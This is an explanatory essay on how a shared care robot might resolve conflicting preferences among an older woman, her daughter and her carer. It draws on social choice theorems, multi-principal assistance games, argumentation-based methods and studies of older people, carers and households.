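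If the robot counted only the effects on the daughter and the carer themselves, such as extra work, the daughter might score the three plans 4, 5 and 6, and the carer 4, 5 and 5. With Ana's scores included, the totals would be 18, 16 and 11, so Ana would pour. But the effects on the daughter aren't sharply separate from her concern for her mother. If she lies awake worrying about her mother using the kettle, she loses sleep herself.

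### What Arrow and Gibbard proved

A designer might hope to avoid comparing scores by using only people's rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that this can't fully work. It applies to two or more people who may rank at least three options in any order. Arrow looked for a rule that always turns their rankings into one consistent group ranking and meets three conditions:

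- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group's order for any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on a third option.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

No rule meets all three. Majority voting fails because the majority's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose Ana still ranks pouring first, being served second and the locked kettle last. Her daughter now ranks being served first, the locked kettle second and pouring last, while the carer ranks the locked kettle first, pouring second and being served last. Two of the three prefer pouring to being served, two prefer being served to the locked kettle, and two prefer the locked kettle to pouring, so whichever option the robot chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

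Groups can still make decisions under Arrow's theorem, but any rule that uses only rankings must break at least one of the theorem's conditions. Adding people's scores avoids this because scores contain more information than rankings, but the designer then has to justify comparing one person's scores with another's. Letting Ana decide breaks the third condition, which would be a serious flaw in a method for electing a government but may be right for deciding who pours her tea.

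The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied whether people have a reason to be honest about their preferences. His 1973 theorem covers procedures that don't use chance, have at least three possible outcomes and allow people to have any preferences. If such a procedure always gives everyone a way of acting that is best for them whatever the others do, one person decides the outcome. In 1978 he extended the result to procedures that use chance. Those that meet the same condition must amount to a lottery between procedures that give one person control and procedures that allow only two outcomes.

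In the tea example, Ana can gain by exaggerating. If the robot adds up scores and she reports 15 for pouring instead of 10, pouring wins by 18 to 17. Her daughter can respond by raising her score for the locked kettle. The worst-case rule doesn't prevent false reports either. If Ana reports 0 for being served instead of 6, the lowest scores become 1, 0 and 0, and she gets to pour. When Ana alone decides, nobody gains by lying, as Gibbard's theorem allows.

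People can also mislead a robot that learns by watching them. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that pools several people's demonstrations and looks for one set of weights to explain them all. In effect, it matches the average of the features it saw. Suppose Ana wants the robot to stay a metre from her chair, but the carer shows it passing at 40 centimetres. Ana can then show it passing at 1.6 metres, which makes the average exactly what she wants. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly work out the most effective misleading demonstration. A family wouldn't need to calculate anything, because people may exaggerate without planning to, for example by saying "I'll never sleep while she has that kettle".

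### When honesty pays

Fickinger and colleagues found a way round Gibbard's result. In their version of the assistance game, several people first do some of the work themselves, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person cares about both stages:

person's total = k × reward from their own work + reward from what the robot does next

Here k is how much a person's own work matters compared with the robot's. Someone who wants to mislead the robot has to do their own work in a way they don't like, and they lose more by doing so when k is larger. Honesty is always the best choice if k is greater than M/g, where M is the largest possible reward and g is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and a worse one.

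In the tea example, M is 10. The gap between the best and second-best plan is 4 points for Ana, 4 for her daughter and 3 for the carer, so g is 3 and k must be greater than 10/3, or about 3.3. A liar would then lose at least 3 × 10/3 = 10 points, as much as anyone could gain from lying. In an earlier paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note that people's own work matters more when they give more demonstrations and less when the robot acts more often. If every morning counts the same, each person would have to make the tea their own way more than three times for every time the robot made it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover people who can't do most of the work themselves, though they are the people an assistive robot can help most.

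Ana may not meet the condition. If she can't lift the kettle, she gets little or no reward from her own work, so she loses almost nothing by misleading the robot. Her carer can do the whole job and would lose more by doing it badly. A robot that trusted people according to how much their own work mattered to them would trust the carer more than Ana. The model also leaves out the effect of one person's work on another. If the carer demonstrates her preference by locking the kettle away, Ana goes without her tea while the robot is learning.

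A smaller k can still reduce the incentive to vote strategically. Fickinger and colleagues considered a vote among three people with three options, where the most popular option wins and ties are broken at random. When only the outcome mattered, a person had a reason to vote strategically under a third of all possible preferences. When the direct reward from choosing an option counted as much as the outcome, that share fell to a ninth.

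Even honest demonstrations usually reveal only a person's first choice. The robot would see Ana pour and the other two lock the kettle away, and it might never learn that all three would be fairly content if it served the tea. To learn the second and third choices, Fickinger and colleagues propose that people take turns choosing an action. The robot carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't picked it before. An action earns more points the earlier people choose it, and the robot then selects one by a lottery that favours high scores.

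This method limits how far the expected result can fall below the best possible sum as the number of actions grows. With only three plans for the tea, it gives each a nearly equal chance. If everyone ranks the plans honestly, the chances are about 32% that Ana pours, 30% that the robot serves the tea, and 38% that it locks the kettle away.

### Weighing reasons instead of scores

Instead of asking how much people want something, a robot can ask why they want it. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, developed such a method for a robot that guides older adults through tests of walking and balance. If a test goes wrong, the carer and the care recipient may disagree about whether to repeat it. The method works like this:

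1. The program lists the options, "repeat" and "don't repeat", and gives both a starting strength of 0.5.
2. Each person can prefer an option, reject it or have no view. Before the session, they choose the reasons they agree with from a list, such as "I'm short on time" or "I support giving second chances".
3. The robot adds observations of its own, such as a loss of balance that suggests a risk of falling.
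4. Every reason has a starting strength between 0 and 1. It supports or attacks an option or another reason.
5. The program calculates the final strengths and selects the stronger option. If there is a tie, the robot can ask for more reasons.

To calculate a final strength, the program adds up the strengths of the supporting reasons and subtracts those of the attacking ones. Call the result E. If E is positive, the strength rises from its starting value s towards 1, and if E is negative, it falls towards 0:

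final strength = s + (1 − s) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

final strength = s − s × E² / (1 + E²) if E is negative

In one of the paper's examples, the carer gives two reasons to repeat a test and the care recipient gives one reason not to. Each reason has a strength of 0.5, so E for "repeat" is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. "Repeat" ends up at 0.6 and "don't repeat" at 0.4. Then the care recipient loses their balance, which raises the strength of the reason "possible risk of falling", which attacks "repeat", from 0.5 to 0.6. E becomes −0.1, and "don't repeat" wins by 0.505 to 0.495.

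Civit and colleagues then ran the calculation for every possible combination of reasons, with all starting strengths at 0.5:

| Who wants to repeat the test | Reasons included | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care recipient | All | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Carer | All | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| Care recipient | All except fall risk | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Carer | All except fall risk | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

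With the fall risk included, the robot almost always avoids repeating the test, whoever wants to repeat it. But these percentages don't predict what would happen in a clinic, because the researchers counted every combination as equally common. Any one of four observations is enough to signal a fall risk, so the risk is present in about 94% of the combinations. The evaluation shows that the formula behaves as its designers intended, but it doesn't show whether patients and carers would find the decisions fair. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) still lists user studies as future work.

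The method makes a decision easy to inspect, but somebody has to set the strength of each reason. Civit and colleagues suggest that users could give more strength to reasons that matter more to them, or that a carer's health-related reasons could count for more because of the carer's expertise. They warn that the second approach could systematically favour carers at the expense of the care recipient's autonomy. Civit's newer work calculates the strengths from each person's own ranking of their reasons. This works well for one person but doesn't solve the problem of comparing people, because Ana's ranking can't show whether her strongest reason outweighs her daughter's.

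Whoever draws the links between reasons also has influence. When all the reasons were present, those linked directly to an option changed the option's strength by 0.11 to 0.15, while those linked through another reason changed it by about 0.01 at most. For example, "I have another appointment soon" has little effect because it only supports "I'm short on time".

The number of reasons matters too. Suppose Ana gives one reason to leave the kettle out, and her daughter and the carer each give one reason to lock it away. If every reason has a strength of 0.5, locking it away wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Even if Ana's reason has a strength of 0.9 and the others stay at 0.5, locking it away still wins, by 0.505 to 0.495. Her daughter can strengthen her side further by splitting "it's dangerous" into "it's heavy" and "it's hot". Someone with aphasia, who may manage only one reason, would be at a disadvantage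 against relatives who can list five. Civit and colleagues suggest adding a check for manipulation, but a fluent relative can gain this advantage without manipulating anyone.

### What older people and carers think

The largest of these opinion studies came from ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a home robot for older people. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on its 21 focus groups, which had 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Older people, informal carers such as relatives, and professional carers met in separate groups and discussed four invented cases.

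In one case, Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and needs to move about. She has the robot bring her bottled water, but her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen with the robot and make hot drinks herself. In another, Louis, 75, often falls but won't let the robot alert his family. He also uses the robot to play poker online.

All three kinds of group looked first for a compromise. If none was possible, older people tended to think the older person's wishes should prevail. Informal carers relied on persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in. Professional carers were less willing to make concessions, partly because they had to divide their time among several clients. Participants generally ranked autonomy above the other values, except when there was serious danger. In every group, the predominant view was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if Louis had told it not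 to. Most would have given him time to get up first, and some would have let him choose whom the robot contacted.

Participants found persuasion more acceptable from a person than from a robot. Some worried that a robot, which can repeat itself indefinitely, could wear an older person down until they complied. They also worried about dependence, because Marie could become dehydrated if the robot refused to bring her a drink and she refused to get up.

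Participants also disagreed about whose interests were legitimate. In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015), which draws on the same groups, some professional carers suspected that Louis's family wanted to stop his gambling to protect their inheritance. Some older participants were more sympathetic to the family, who might have to deal with his debts. Many thought his sons should make decisions about him, although his daughters-in-law did much of the caring. These participants gave priority to blood relatives, whereas a rule based on who gives the care would give the daughters-in-law more say. They wanted medical staff to decide whether Louis should use walking sticks or a frame.

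The groups show which arguments people find natural but not how common each view is, and Draper and Sorell deliberately did not count opinions. The project's target user was mentally able and lived alone, so the priority participants gave to autonomy may not apply to someone with advanced dementia.

More recent interviews had similar results. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, a 2025 study, residents, relatives and care staff considered what a robot should do when it reminds a resident about a therapy session and the resident refuses to go. They all put the resident's autonomy first, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage the resident before accepting the refusal.

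### Whether the owner should decide

A robot's owner isn't always the person it helps. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll with 325 responses about two invented patients. Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself. Jack, 42, is severely obese and has lost movement on one side after a stroke. Their doctors have told Emma to stop drinking and Jack to eat healthily, but Emma asks her robot for alcohol and Jack asks his for junk food.

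More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey the patient at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Of those who said it should always obey a patient who owned it, almost half said it should never obey a patient who didn't. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents were evenly split. They weren't a representative sample, but the contrast suggests that ownership influences people who wouldn't say it should matter.

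There are good reasons not to let ownership decide whose preferences the robot follows. Emma's illness and her wish for a drink are the same whoever paid for the robot. If ownership decided, a patient who could afford a robot would control her own diet, while one who borrowed the same robot from a hospital would not. An owner can reasonably set conditions on how people treat the robot and when they must return it, but that doesn't give the owner a right to decide what someone drinks in her own home.

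A rule based on ownership also leaves out how much a person depends on the robot. A refusal is worse for Emma than for someone who could fetch the drink herself, as with Ana's coffee on the high shelf. Some commenters on the poll suggested that the robot should refuse once or twice and then obey, or that the patient and doctor should program it together.

### Households that share a robot

Conflicts also arise over what a robot may record and where it may go. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, invited 36 people aged 3 to 67, from 15 US households, to design privacy features for a shared home robot. The participants met a real robot in a room laid out as a living room, and the team told them from the start that a person was steering it.

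Members of the same household sometimes disagreed about which rooms the robot could enter and how long it could keep recordings. One mother suggested sending the robot to check on her daughter in her room. The daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off, and the mother could then imagine them taking turns switching it on and off. Other participants worried that someone they lived with could use the robot to spy on them. Six of the eight households with children under 18 discussed parental controls, which they expected to loosen as the children grew up.

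Most participants liked the idea of a separate profile for each person. The robot could announce itself to one person and stay quiet around another, and it could send a reminder only to the person concerned. About half of the households wanted to restrict what guests could do with the robot, and several suggested a guest mode that would keep the household's data private. Participants distrusted manufacturers. Many wanted the robot to store data at home, and almost all households wanted physical controls such as an off button or a camera cover.

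Profiles work when the robot can treat people differently, but they can't settle a disagreement about whether to lock away the only kettle. To apply the right profile, the robot also has to recognise faces or voices, so it may need to collect more data about people to protect their privacy. The study didn't select participants for needing care. A teenager can leave the room when the robot comes in, but Ana may need help to do so, and a profile that gave Ana's daughter parental controls over her would treat Ana as a child.

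### What each rule gets wrong

*Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, by Civit, Stower and colleagues, lists nine things a robot could do when two people want different things. It could wait for them to agree, pick a preference at random, follow the expert, find an alternative, follow the preference with the greatest weight, take turns in proportion to the weights, use an optimisation program, discuss the matter with one of them, or discuss it with both. In the paper's example, a nutritionist has told the robot that its user should have less sugar, and the user asks for a soda. If the robot always follows the expert, the user may stop trusting it and fetch the soda themselves. Ana couldn't fetch it herself, so her robot wouldn't get this sign that she disagreed with the rule.

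The simplest alternative is to put one user in charge. *COMMET*, a home robot system from 2025, gives GPT-4o five examples of what its user prefers in conflicts with other people, such as when someone else is using the space the robot needs or trying to give it a command. GPT-4o then predicts what the user would want in a new conflict. The other person's wishes count only as far as the user would take them into account. If Ana is the user, this is reasonable for deciding where to put her cup, but not for deciding whether to stop filming the carer when the carer asks.

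Putting the care recipient first, with limits, deals with that case and fits what most people in the ACCOMPANY groups wanted. Ana would pour her own tea unless that was seriously dangerous, and other people would control what the robot did to them. The limits are the weak point, because a relative can present almost any preference as a safety concern. A designer could require whoever wants a limit to show that serious harm is likely and that no milder plan would prevent it. Locking the kettle away would fail this test if the robot could instead fill it with just enough water for one cup. The rule can also give too little weight to what carers lose. Louis's decision about the alarm left him on the floor for a long time, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him while he recovered.

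Weighting everyone's preferences takes those losses into account, and it can let several people's moderate interests outweigh one person's trivial one. But the robot can't learn the weights from behaviour, so the designer's choice of weights decides what it does. If Ana gets a weight of 2 and the others get 1, the robot pours, but if everyone gets 1, it locks the kettle away. It would be more honest to debate that choice openly than to leave it in a settings file.

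Negotiation can produce a new plan, which the other rules can't. Suppose the three people agree that the robot will put one cup of water in the kettle and steady it while Ana pours, and they score this plan 8, 6 and 6. Its sum is 20 and its lowest score is 6, so it beats all three original plans on both measures. But negotiation also favours people who are articulate, stubborn or powerful. One professional carer in the ACCOMPANY groups would have told Louis that he could no longer have support at home unless he accepted the fall alarm. If Ana depends on her daughter's help, she may find it hard to refuse her daughter's proposal, and a robot that records her "yes" as a preference will miss that pressure.

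An agreement made before the robot is installed would settle some questions before anyone is upset. Many ACCOMPANY participants thought that people who had accepted a robot should keep to what they had agreed. But Ana would have to decide about situations she has never experienced, and she might agree because the alternative is a care home. Holding her to the agreement later would raise the same conflict between her past and present wishes as her coffee rule does.

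Draper and Sorell favour such agreements, but only with safeguards. The person should learn what the robot can do, help choose which functions to use, and know how to refuse or withdraw cooperation. They suggest a trial period with the robot, and perhaps one without it, so that she can compare. She should normally be able to stop the robot from sharing data with particular relatives or professionals. If she repeatedly departs from the agreement, the first response should be to talk with her, because the agreement may be at fault.

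For Ana, the agreement could state that she decides about her own food and drink, that the carer decides whether the robot films her, and that the robot calls for help if Ana stays on the floor for ten minutes. It could also name someone outside the family whom Ana can ask to change it. The kettle would stay out, with one cup of water in it, until Ana or her daughter had a reason to discuss it again.
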